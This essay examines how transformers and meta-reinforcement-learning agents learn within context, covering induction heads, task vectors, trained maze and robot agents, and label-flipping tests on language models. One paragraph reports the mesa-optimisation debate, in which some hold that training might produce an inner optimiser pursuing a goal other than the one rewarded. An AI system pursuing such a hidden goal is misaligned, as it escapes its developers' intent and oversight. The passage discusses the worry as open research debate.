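*Attention heads* and *feedforward blocks* do most of the network's computation. An attention head gives a weight to each token in the visible history, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's representation. A feedforward block processes each token's representation separately. A typical layer has several heads and one feedforward block.

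### Copying what came next

Suppose a prompt reads

7 K 3 Q 7

and the model has to predict the next token. The sequence is arbitrary, but K followed 7 last time, so K is a sensible guess. Two attention heads in different layers can produce it:

1. The first head adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. K's representation now includes "after 7", the 3's includes "after K", and so on.
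2. At the final 7, the second head looks for a representation that includes "after 7", and finds K.
3. The second head copies K towards the output, which makes K more probable as the next token.

The second head is an *induction head*. If 7 had occurred three times, followed twice by K and once by Q, a statistical version of the head could average over the matches and give K a probability of two thirds.

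Induction heads work even on tokens that never appeared together in training. Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) detect these heads by giving a model 50 random tokens twice in a row and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. An induction head therefore performs only one procedure but can apply it to a wide range of content, like the network that could repeat any vector.

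According to Yin and Steinhardt's summary, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared in small models just as the models began to benefit more from long contexts. Later work found a role for them in larger models too. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) blocked the copying pattern in 1 per cent of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. This hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely.

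### A task in a single vector

Copying cannot explain how a model continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow", which is not in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can compress such examples into one list of numbers. They gave the model the examples with an irrelevant last item, "Plum", and recorded the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave it only "Corn →" and replaced the activations at that arrow with the recorded ones, which they call a *task vector*.

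Across 18 simple tasks, models given the vector instead of examples kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could also override the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed "give the next letter" but the researchers inserted the vector for "make it a capital", the model capitalised the letter 77 per cent of the time.

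Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built similar vectors from the outputs of 10 of the 448 attention heads in the model GPT-J. Adding these *function vectors* to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions it could answer with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

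Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the main induction heads still greatly reduced performance. Some heads do a little of both jobs, and Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from this overlap. They also found that some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, while none had changed in the other direction.

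### Why a task vector could mean either

Task vectors look like strong evidence of identification. A few French words with their translations contain no information about the next French word, so its translation must come from the model's weights. The vector apparently selects translation from among the tasks the model can already do. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Adding the vector in a late layer has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to do the task.

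But a vector can also represent a new task. A network that used ridge regression to estimate the eight numbers that define a regression task would have a task vector even if it had stored no tasks from training. This is consistent with how Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning. They divide it into an algorithm that turns examples into a vector and a rule that applies the vector, and they give a linear classifier as an example of such a rule.

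*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers another interpretation. It shows that in simplified transformers trained on regression, task vectors form as weighted sums of the examples in the prompt. When such a vector is inserted into a new prompt, it acts like a single worked example that combines the originals. The model could use that example to recognise a task or to learn one.

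Todd and colleagues also took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the *last* country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was given ten examples. The same method reached only 6 per cent for translating the last word into French. A vector can therefore do more than select one stored task, though the new task still combined familiar parts.

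A single vector also fails to capture some of what examples do. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity for the output of each attention head:

u = w × u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, and u′ is its output when it ignores them. The number w is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several questions and applied them to prompts without examples, a method they call a *task operator*. Because w multiplies u′, its effect depends on the new input. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-8B, which scored zero on all four tasks without help:

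| Task | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 69% | 49% | 37% | 67% |
| Upper case | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Reversing | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Removing duplicates | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |

The tasks also differed in where they needed the operator. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, translation needed it only at the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the arrow, while reversing also needed it at the input and output tokens. So examples do more than switch on a task at one place in the network, at least for harder tasks. But reversing a sequence is hardly new to a language model, so this is weak evidence that the model learned anything new.

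Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, also report separate heads for "recognition" and "learning", but they use the words differently. Recognition means working out which labels are allowed, such as "positive" and "negative", and learning means matching texts to those labels. When they removed 3 per cent of the heads in Llama3-8B, chosen for their role in recognition, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent. Removing the same number of learning heads left most answers within the allowed labels but made them less accurate. The two jobs seem separable, but Yang and colleagues' "learning" may include a good deal of task identification, because a model that has read millions of film reviews can match a review to "positive" without learning a new task.

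### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Some researchers think transformers learn from a prompt by running a version of their own training algorithm inside the forward pass. The linear case is simple enough to write out. Suppose the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the model to fit is y = Wx. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

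ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the usual non-linear step can compute exactly this. It compares x with each xᵢ by multiplying them, uses the result as a weight on yᵢ, and adds up the weighted yᵢ.

For the two points used earlier, (1, 1.6) and (2, 2.9), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the head computes 0.2 × (1.6 × 3 + 2.9 × 6) = 4.44. Gradient descent gives the same answer, because one step moves the slope from 0 to 1.48, and 1.48 × 3 is 4.44. The slope is only implicit in the activations. To prepare for another step, the layer can also subtract from each yᵢ the part that the current slope explains. The next layer then repeats the calculation on what is left.

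This procedure needs no stored tasks, so it is a clear case of inner learning that goes beyond identification, though only for linear functions. Dong and colleagues show that it can also arise when each x and y is a separate token, as in a real prompt. The first layer joins each x with its y, and the later layers run a variant of gradient descent.

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues made the much bolder claim that GPT models implicitly do this with ordinary language. They pointed to a mathematical correspondence between attention and gradient descent, and reported that learning from examples in a prompt resembled *fine-tuning*, which means training the weights further on those examples.

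Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the fact that a transformer can run gradient descent is not evidence that training on text makes it do so. The best-known construction of such a transformer would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of LLaMA-7B's weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also builds into the weights a step size that depends on the number of examples, although that number varies between prompts.

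Their other main argument is that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but language models often change their predictions when the examples in a prompt appear in a different order. LLaMA-7B was also more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that depend on it. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples from a prompt, its predictions differed clearly from those it made after reading them.

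These results are strong evidence against an exact equivalence. They are weaker evidence against a looser one, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the many parts of the model where gradient descent might take place, and they consider the question open. Even if language models never run gradient descent, they could learn new tasks by some other procedure, including one that is sensitive to the order of the examples.

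### Four circuits in a small transformer

It is hard to trace a whole computation from input to output in a large model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, from April 2026, does so for a transformer with only two layers. The researchers trained it on sequences of ten symbols from a fixed set of *Markov chains*, in which the chances of the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these chances, so one might usually follow A with B, and another might usually follow A with C. The researchers then tested the transformer on those chains and on new ones.

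They found four strategies, each with its own *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together do a job:

| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from the sequence alone | Symbol counter | Statistical induction head |
| Identifies a trained chain, then uses its stored table | Recogniser based on symbol counts | Task recognition head |

The researchers traced the circuits by replacing the information passing along one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed.

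Despite its name, the *task recognition head* is a circuit that spans both layers. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce a task vector. The last feedforward block combines this vector with the current symbol to compute the probability of each possible next symbol.

Several tests support this account. During training, vectors from the same chain came to form separate clusters. When the researchers inserted a vector from a chain B sequence while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted using B's table. The vectors also seemed to encode how probable each trained chain was, given the sequence, rather than the pair frequencies, so the network identifies the task in nearly the way the Bayesian account describes.

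However, the same type of circuit can also learn new chains. The researchers built a reduced network that could encode, average and decode but could not form an induction head. With few training chains, it memorised them, even when its task vector had room for a full table of 100 probabilities. With enough chains and enough room in the vector, it made nearly ideal predictions on chains it had never seen. So finding a task vector doesn't show that a network only identifies tasks.

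The experiments also help reconcile the two explanations of why networks switch from memorising to generalising. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit about doubled the number of training chains the network needed before it generalised, which supports the idea of a race between circuits. But a second limit, at an estimated 7,000 chains, seemed to depend on how many tables the network could store and retrieve.

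It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Text has dependencies far longer than one symbol, and a model with dozens of layers could contain many circuits that share parts. The researchers note that nobody had yet found the circuit behind task vectors in large language models. They think early layers may gather evidence about the task and later layers may act on it. This fits the experiments on language models, but it is a much less precise explanation than tracing a circuit would provide.

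### Smooth behaviour from separate parts

Distinct circuits can produce behaviour that changes gradually. In the simplified model that Nguyen and Reddy used to explain their results, a memorising part and a copying part each give a score for the label "plus", and the network adds the two scores:

P(plus) = 1 / (1 + e^−(memory score + copying score))

Suppose the network has memorised an item as "plus", with a score of 2, but the prompt labels it "minus". As the copying score goes from 0 to −4, the probability of "plus" falls smoothly from 88 to 12 per cent. Somebody who saw only the answers would find no boundary between memory and copying, although the two are separate mechanisms that compete throughout.

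On new Markov chains, an induction head and a well-trained task recognition head can make almost the same predictions in different ways. Evidence from inside the network can distinguish them and help predict what will happen outside the test, since a circuit that only retrieves stored transition tables cannot learn a new one.

For language models, the important question is whether the later layers use a task vector to retrieve a known skill or treat its numbers as the description of a new task. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues mostly tested familiar tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, where inserting the vector should work in either case. A more informative test would use vectors from a task that could not have been in the training data.

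## How general the learning of deep reinforcement learning agents is

Most evidence about how generally reinforcement learning agents learn comes from their behaviour. Researchers train an agent on many related tasks, freeze its weights, and then change the tasks in a known way.

### Bigger mazes and new photographs

In 2016, Duan and colleagues let their agent attempt each task several times. The agent kept its memory from one attempt, or *episode*, to the next and lost it only when the task changed. Training maximized the total reward across all of a task's episodes, so the agent could gain by exploring in the first episode and using what it found in the second.

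In one test, the agent had to find a target in a maze, seeing only small images of its surroundings. It trained on 1,000 combinations of layout and target in mazes of 5 by 5 cells, with two episodes in each. The researchers then tried it on new combinations, in larger mazes, and for up to five episodes:

| | New 5 by 5 mazes | New 9 by 9 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the target, episode 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
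| Episode 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| Episode 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |
| Mazes where the second path was no longer than the first | 91.7% | 71.4% |

These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly. The agent from that run also explored and then reused what it had found in mazes larger than any in training, though less well. Its second path was 25 per cent shorter than its first in small mazes and 16 per cent shorter in large ones. After the second episode, where training had always stopped, paths became slightly longer again, although an agent that remembered the target could have kept taking the best route. Even in small mazes, the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

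Duan and colleagues also tested random decision problems with ten states and five actions, where the agent had to discover what each action did and how much reward it gave. With 10 episodes per problem, the agent collected 156.2 points and the best algorithm designed by people collected 150.2. With 100 episodes, the agent collected 1,913.7 and the best such algorithm collected 1,973.9. They suspected that longer problems were harder for the outer reinforcement learning algorithm to train on. A separate test on slot machines with 50 levers supports this. Their agent had scored lower than the Gittins index there, but the same kind of network matched the index after training to copy its choices, so the network could represent a better strategy than training by reward had found.

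Wang and colleagues used a task from a 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent sees the same two photographs up to ten times, on randomly chosen sides of a screen. One photograph always earns a point and the other always loses one. Wang and colleagues then fixed the agent's weights and tested it on photographs from a set of 1,000 that it had never seen. For each new pair, its first choice was a guess, but a well-trained agent always picked the right photograph from the second choice onwards. Only 43 per cent of training runs with the better of two network designs reached this level.

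The agent learns from one example, even when the images are complex and new to it. But like the network that repeats any vector, it applies one fixed procedure to new content. From the start, that procedure is built on the facts that exactly one of the photographs gives a reward and that this will not change.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when such an assumption fails. They trained agents on slot machines whose two payout rates always added up to 100 per cent, the shortcut described earlier. On machines with unrelated rates, these agents did worse than agents trained on such machines. Transfer between machines whose rates added up to 100 was good, but better from easy machines to hard ones than the reverse. Agents trained only on rates of 25 and 75 per cent did about as well on the harder 40 and 60 machines as agents trained on those. Agents trained only on the 40 and 60 machines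 transferred relatively poorly to the easier ones. The distance between training and test is the same in both directions, so distance alone doesn't determine how well an agent transfers.

### Did a learning algorithm emerge?

In 2018 many of the same researchers at DeepMind based a theory of the brain on these agents. They proposed that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly by itself through changes in its activity. To support this, they used a recurrent network, usually with 48 units, to simulate several experiments on animals and people. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks and then fixed its weights.

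The network kept improving within each new task. In one simulation, the better of two levers switched rarely in some sessions and often in others. Like people, the network learned faster from recent results when conditions were changing quickly. When the researchers suppressed the two units whose activity best tracked the rate of change, the network learned more slowly. So the speed of its learning within a task depended on its activations and had little to do with the learning rate the researchers used to train its weights.

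Another simulation tested planning. The network moved around a fixed map of 32 states, with rewards that changed places in every episode. The rewards had over a billion possible arrangements, and the network did nearly as well as possible on arrangements that were not in its training. It was given each arrangement in advance and had five steps to process it before it moved. The map never changed, so the result doesn't show how the network would do on unfamiliar maps.

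In 2020, Adam Scholl interpreted this work as a relatively clear case of *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a system that runs its own optimisation process. People who work on AI safety worry about this because the inner process might optimise for a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The researchers had said that a second learning algorithm will emerge whenever a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. These conditions are easy to satisfy, so Scholl took the work as tentative evidence that mesa-optimisation is hard to avoid.

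Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this was "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent can't observe everything that matters, the best action depends on what it has seen so far, so any good policy has to use its history. A bandit agent that tries both levers and settles on the better one is doing what the problem requires. Shah thought it reasonable to describe this either as conditioning on observations or as a separate learning algorithm. He was troubled that readers were treating an expected result as important new evidence.

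Scholl replied that the researchers had seemed surprised, although nearly all of them had published on machine learning. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed with Shah and added that the results were not evidence about the network's internal structure, which is what the term mesa-optimisation refers to. Another suggestion was that such an agent might just repeat whatever had recently given the most reward. Gwern Branwen answered that this rule is suboptimal and would need only one unit to track the winner, whereas these networks appeared to track the quantities that an ideal Bayesian player needs.

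Shah seems right about the theory. If a task has something hidden in it, training will favour policies that use history, so finding one is unsurprising. But the theory concerns performance on the training tasks, and two policies that do equally well on those tasks can behave completely differently on others. The agent with the payout-rate shortcut and the agent without it both depend on their history, so calling either one a learning algorithm establishes very little about how general its learning is. Scholl's worry depends on how general such learning is when training is broader than a few simulated experiments.

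### Billions of steps in generated worlds

One way to get broader learning is to generate far more varied tasks. In 2023, DeepMind did this with AdA, an agent trained in simulated 3D worlds. Each task combines a landscape, a set of objects, a goal, and rules such as "if these two objects touch, they turn into a third". Some of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and has a memory of earlier attempts. During training, an automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

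AdA improved over a few attempts at tasks it had not been trained on, including some hand-designed ones, while its weights stayed fixed. It adapted about as quickly as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all improved its adaptation, much as task diversity helped the small transformers.

This is much stronger evidence of general learning than the maze results, because the agent could have met only a tiny share of the possible combinations during training. But the test worlds used the same physics, controls and kinds of rule as the training worlds, and AdA was not tested on a different kind of task, such as learning a card game. In the terms used earlier, its test tasks were new tasks and new combinations within a very large known family.

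*Algorithm distillation*, which Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, produces an inner learner in a different way. The researchers first had an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn many tasks separately, and recorded everything it did from the start of training to the end. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Its input spans several episodes, so it can predict the actions well only if it models how the behaviour improves from one episode to the next. This requires records of the early, unskilled play, because expert play alone shows no improvement to imitate.

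On a new task, the trained transformer starts badly but improves without any change to its weights, sometimes with less experience than the original algorithm needed. The tests changed where the reward was. In one, the better levers were nearly always odd-numbered during training and nearly always even-numbered in the test. This is a good test, because an agent that had only learned to prefer odd-numbered levers would fail it. In others, the agent had to find a goal in a new position in a dark room or a pool. But the range of tasks was narrow, and there was little evidence that the transformer had copied a general algorithm rather than just a good way of searching for hidden rewards.

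### Between trained conditions and beyond them

Simulated robots allow a more controlled test, because researchers can vary one physical factor at a time. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded data from 20 variants of each task. One part of the agent compresses recent experience into a list of numbers that describes the current variant, and the rest uses that list to choose actions. The list is all zeros at the start of a test, and the agent updates it at every step.

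The tests outside the training ranges were of two kinds. Some used values that lay between trained values, and others went beyond them. The table shows average scores in the first attempt for the researchers' best method:

| Simulated robot and what varied | Test variants from the training ranges | Test variants outside the ranges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Between trained values* | | | |
| Cheetah, target speed | 706 | 756 | +7% |
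| Finger, target speed | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker, target speed | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| *Beyond trained values* | | | |
| Cheetah, body length and speed | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger, length and speed | 972 | 887 | −9% |
| Walker, length and speed | 937 | 788 | −16% |
| Ant, direction of travel | 756 | 411 | −46% |

Some variants may be easier than others, so small differences mean little. Still, the agents clearly lost almost no performance between trained values and lost more beyond them, though usually not all of it. The folk theory about interpolation does fit here, probably because "between" has a plain meaning for a factor such as speed.

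Nakhaei and colleagues then changed the task itself, using Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its ML10 test trains an agent on ten families of tasks and tests it on five others. Success fell from 83.5 per cent on the training families to 15.0 per cent on the new ones. With 45 training families, success rose to 24.0 per cent on new families, though it was only 58.7 per cent on the training families. More diverse training tasks again helped, but most attempts at new families still failed.

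Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report that a later system did much better, succeeding on more than half of its attempts at new families, whether it had trained on 10 families or 45. The agent's memory is a small network that stores what has just happened by slightly correcting its own weights at each step, using gradient descent. These weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each episode, while all the other weights stay fixed throughout the test. A second memory keeps a short summary of every earlier episode. Storing memories in weights makes the distinction between weights and activations less clear. But the corrections disappear as quickly as activations do, and outer learning determines how the agent makes them, so it still seems fair to call the process inner learning.

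Najar and colleagues also switched off parts of the memory, and the results make the headline figure look less like the learning of new skills. In ML10, the agent barely needed the corrections at test time. The researchers attribute this to ML10 showing the agent where the goal is, so that adapting mainly means identifying the task family. The agent's internal summaries also placed the test tasks near related training tasks. That fits the hypothesis that such agents find the most similar trained task and act accordingly, which can work well in this benchmark because some new task families resemble trained ones. For example, the agent is tested on closing a door after training on opening one.

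However, the agent did more than replay old skills, since its success on new families in ML10 stayed at around 30 per cent without the summaries of its earlier episodes with them. The corrections also made a large difference in two other tests, one in which the arm had to push an object to a hidden goal and one in which the agent searched a maze with no reward until it reached the target. But those tests used new goals and starting points in familiar kinds of task, so METTA's best evidence for learning during a test comes from different experiments from its best evidence for handling new families.

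### Language models that practise across attempts

The agents described so far began training with random weights. A pretrained language model starts a new task with a lot of knowledge, but it often explores poorly. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately, so it doesn't reward a model for using one attempt to gather information for the next.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this in a system called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, and then starts again with these notes and the earlier attempts in its prompt. Training credits an attempt with its own reward and with part of the rewards that follow:

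credit for attempt n = reward(n) + 0.6 × reward(n + 1) + 0.6² × reward(n + 2)

If the model fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt, for a reward of 1, the three attempts receive credits of 0.36, 0.6 and 1, ignoring a further discount for slow play. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the first two attempts no credit. Training also rewards reflections according to what happens next, so both useful failures and useful reflections become more likely.

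With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, LaMer raised the success rate over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Both methods used the same number of training attempts. The results most relevant to unfamiliar tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. On two types of chore left out of training, LaMer succeeded 81.0 and 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

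The gains are large, but ordinary reinforcement learning also did fairly well on the new chores, so a good part of the success must come from skills that carry over without special training in adaptation. The new chores also take place in the same kind of household and use the same kind of text commands as the old ones. They differ from the training tasks about as much as Meta-World's new task families do, or perhaps less.

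*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing on different games from those used in training. Its method, ORBIT, trains a language model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model plays three episodes of each game in a row, with the full record in its prompt and no written reflections, and its reward is the number of episodes it wins. The test games are a maze, where the model can see only a small part at a time, and Mastermind, where it must work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

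After this training, Qwen3-14B matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 on the two unseen games. It also did far better than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and larger models gained more. These results suggest that the model learned something about how to use early attempts, not only how to play five games.

Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, since in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and uses structured feedback to narrow it down. The maze doesn't closely resemble any training game, so it is the more interesting test. Lin and colleagues kept both games out of reinforcement learning, but they are well-known kinds of puzzle, and the model's earlier training on much of the web surely included text about them. ORBIT may therefore have taught the model to explore and remember, while the model's knowledge of mazes and code-breaking came from that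 text. Games with invented rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are better suited to distinguishing what the model learned from ORBIT from what it already knew.

### When the weights keep changing

All of these agents have to learn a new task using only what outer learning gave them. Other systems still use part of ordinary training. DiscoRL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses a network to discover a rule for training other agents. During discovery, many agents play Atari video games. The network takes each agent's predictions and rewards as input and produces targets for the agent, and gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights to bring it closer to those targets. The researchers then adjust the network so that agents trained this way score higher.

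The resulting rule beat all existing rules on Atari and outperformed several leading algorithms on games not used to discover it. This transfer is wider than METTA's or AdA's, because the new games can have different images, controls and aims. But the learning rule is what transfers, rather than a trained agent. On each new game, a fresh agent starts with random weights and needs a very large amount of play to become good. The discovered rule determines what the agent should learn from its experience, and gradient descent fits the network to the new game. Gradient descent was already general before DiscoRL existed, which is part of the reason the rule works so widely.

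A much simpler method also changes the agent's weights. Researchers train an agent on many tasks in the ordinary way, without trying to make it a fast learner, and then fine-tune it on the new task. In 2022, Zhao Mandi, Pieter Abbeel and Stephen James compared this method with meta-reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees images. Fine-tuning did as well or better when the test tasks were different tasks rather than variations of the trained ones.

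That finding weakens the case that these agents had learned how to learn. An agent with a general procedure for learning new tasks should have its clearest advantage over one without it on new tasks, but the advantage seems to shrink or vanish there. The comparison is from 2022 and doesn't cover AdA or pretrained language models, which trained on much more varied material. It is also partly a comparison of speed, because fine-tuning needs further training on each new task, whereas a good inner learner can adapt within a few attempts. Branwen described the same trade-off between Dactyl and PPO.

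Most of these agents therefore seem to learn new tasks well within a family of tasks and much less well outside it. They aren't just picking from a list of trained tasks, since they cope with mazes, photographs and generated worlds that were not in their training. On Kirsch and colleagues' axes, AdA comes closest to learning to learn among the agents that did not start from a language model, but only if we count different tasks in its worlds as significantly different. The robot-arm agents are closer to task identification when they face a new family, because much of their success there appears to come from resemblance to trained tasks. ORBIT's model gives the best evidence of carrying a habit of exploration from one kind of game to another, but we can't tell how much of this comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining on text without knowing what language models can already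 learn from a prompt.

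## Whether language models learn new tasks from their context

Examples in the context can raise a language model's score because the model recognises a task it learned in training or because it learns a new one. Researchers first tried to distinguish the two by changing the labels on the examples. Later they gave models languages, laws and procedures that the training data almost certainly did not contain.

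### One prompt with four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt shows four labelled film reviews and then asks for the label of a fifth, "I loved every minute". An experimenter can keep the reviews and change only the labels:

| | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | positive | negative | 7 |
| "Two wasted hours" | negative | positive | positive | 3 |
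| "Funny and moving" | positive | negative | negative | 7 |
| "A dull, clumsy sequel" | negative | negative | positive | 3 |
| *Answer from recognising the task* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Answer from learning the pairs* | positive | a guess | negative | 7 |

With correct labels, recognition and learning lead to the same answer, so success doesn't distinguish them.

With random labels, the pairs contain no usable rule, so a model that still answers "positive" must be relying on what it learned about reviews in training. The examples show only what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed.

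Flipped labels put learning from the examples in conflict with using prior knowledge. If the model labels a positive input "negative", it has followed the examples over its prior knowledge. An answer of "positive" is less informative, because the model may still be able to learn the reversed rule but give more weight to what it knew before.

Using symbols as labels removes the habit altogether. Nothing in training links 7 with praise, so the model has to learn the link from the pairs. This is the cleanest of the four tests of learning, but a modest one, because the model can already tell praise from complaint and only has to learn which of the two symbols goes with which.

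### Bigger models follow the labels

Early results suggested that models were recognising tasks they already knew rather than learning new ones. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the context. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones typically lowered accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. The models apparently used the examples to learn the format, the possible labels and the kind of text, but made little use of which label went with which text.

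A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that this depended on size. They flipped the labels on seven datasets and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Small models' scores barely changed. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of one of OpenAI's largest models fell from about 90 per cent to less than 25 per cent. Large models were also much better at learning from examples with meaningless labels. Training models to follow instructions strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than their ability to learn new ones.

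Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition with random labels and learning with symbols. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). They assigned the symbols afresh for every prompt to keep a model from benefiting from a symbol's existing associations, since even "0" leaned towards "negative".

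Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed some recognition, beating chance by around 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples, and neither larger models nor more examples improved this much. Learning, tested with symbols in place of labels, improved little in small models as examples were added, but steeply in the largest. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with symbols as with correct labels. LLaMA-65B was still improving but was further behind.

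These results largely explain why Min's group saw so little learning, since most of its experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples. The ability to learn pairs grew more slowly for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment, which is easier.

Pan and colleagues' definition of learning requires less than learning to learn. They define recognition as using the texts and the set of labels but not which label belongs to which text, so a model that used the pairs to identify a task from its training would count as a learner. They concede that a large model might map the new pattern back to a concept it already has, and say this may be an advanced form of recognition.

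Still, the models did more than match two symbols to two familiar words. If the prompt had said that the task was sentiment, one clear example would have been enough to show which symbol meant "positive". But accuracy kept rising up to 32 examples, perhaps because the prompt didn't describe the task and the model also had to infer that the symbols stood for sentiment rather than length or subject.

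### Competition during pretraining

Recognition and learning can also interfere with each other while a model is training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the random-label and symbol tests to 16 versions of each model, saved at different points in training. They counted the two abilities as competing when one improved and the other worsened, each by more than one percentage point. They calculated the intensity of the competition by dividing the loss by the gain, so a 3-point fall in recognition with a 2-point rise in learning would give an intensity of 1.5.

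Every model the researchers checked showed some competition between the two abilities, and in some models it occurred in more than half of the intervals. Across ten models, those with more intense competition tended to be worse at ordinary in-context learning by the end of training (a correlation of −0.714). In larger models, competition began earlier but there was less of it on average, which the researchers attribute to these models having more room for both abilities.

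The frequency of these opposite movements is weak evidence of real competition, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation is hard to interpret too, since larger models had less competition and would probably score higher anyway. Better evidence for the trade-off comes from combining two versions of a model, one best at recognition and the other best at learning. Two small models combined this way beat a single model with more than twice their weights, though combining models often helps for other reasons.

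If the trade-off is real, a language model can lose some of its ability to learn from a prompt as training continues, much as the small transformers did when they switched from copying to memory. But nothing in these results suggests that large models lose this ability permanently.

### A language from one grammar book

Tasks that use symbols as labels are usually familiar apart from the labels, so translating a language with very little written text is a harder test. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models a word list, a small collection of translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar book, and asked them to translate into and out of Kalamang.

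The best models at the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang, on a measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book in one prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

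This is close to the alien language that Demski thought GPT-3 could never learn from its prompt. Part of the problem was that a whole grammar book would not have fit in GPT-3's context window.

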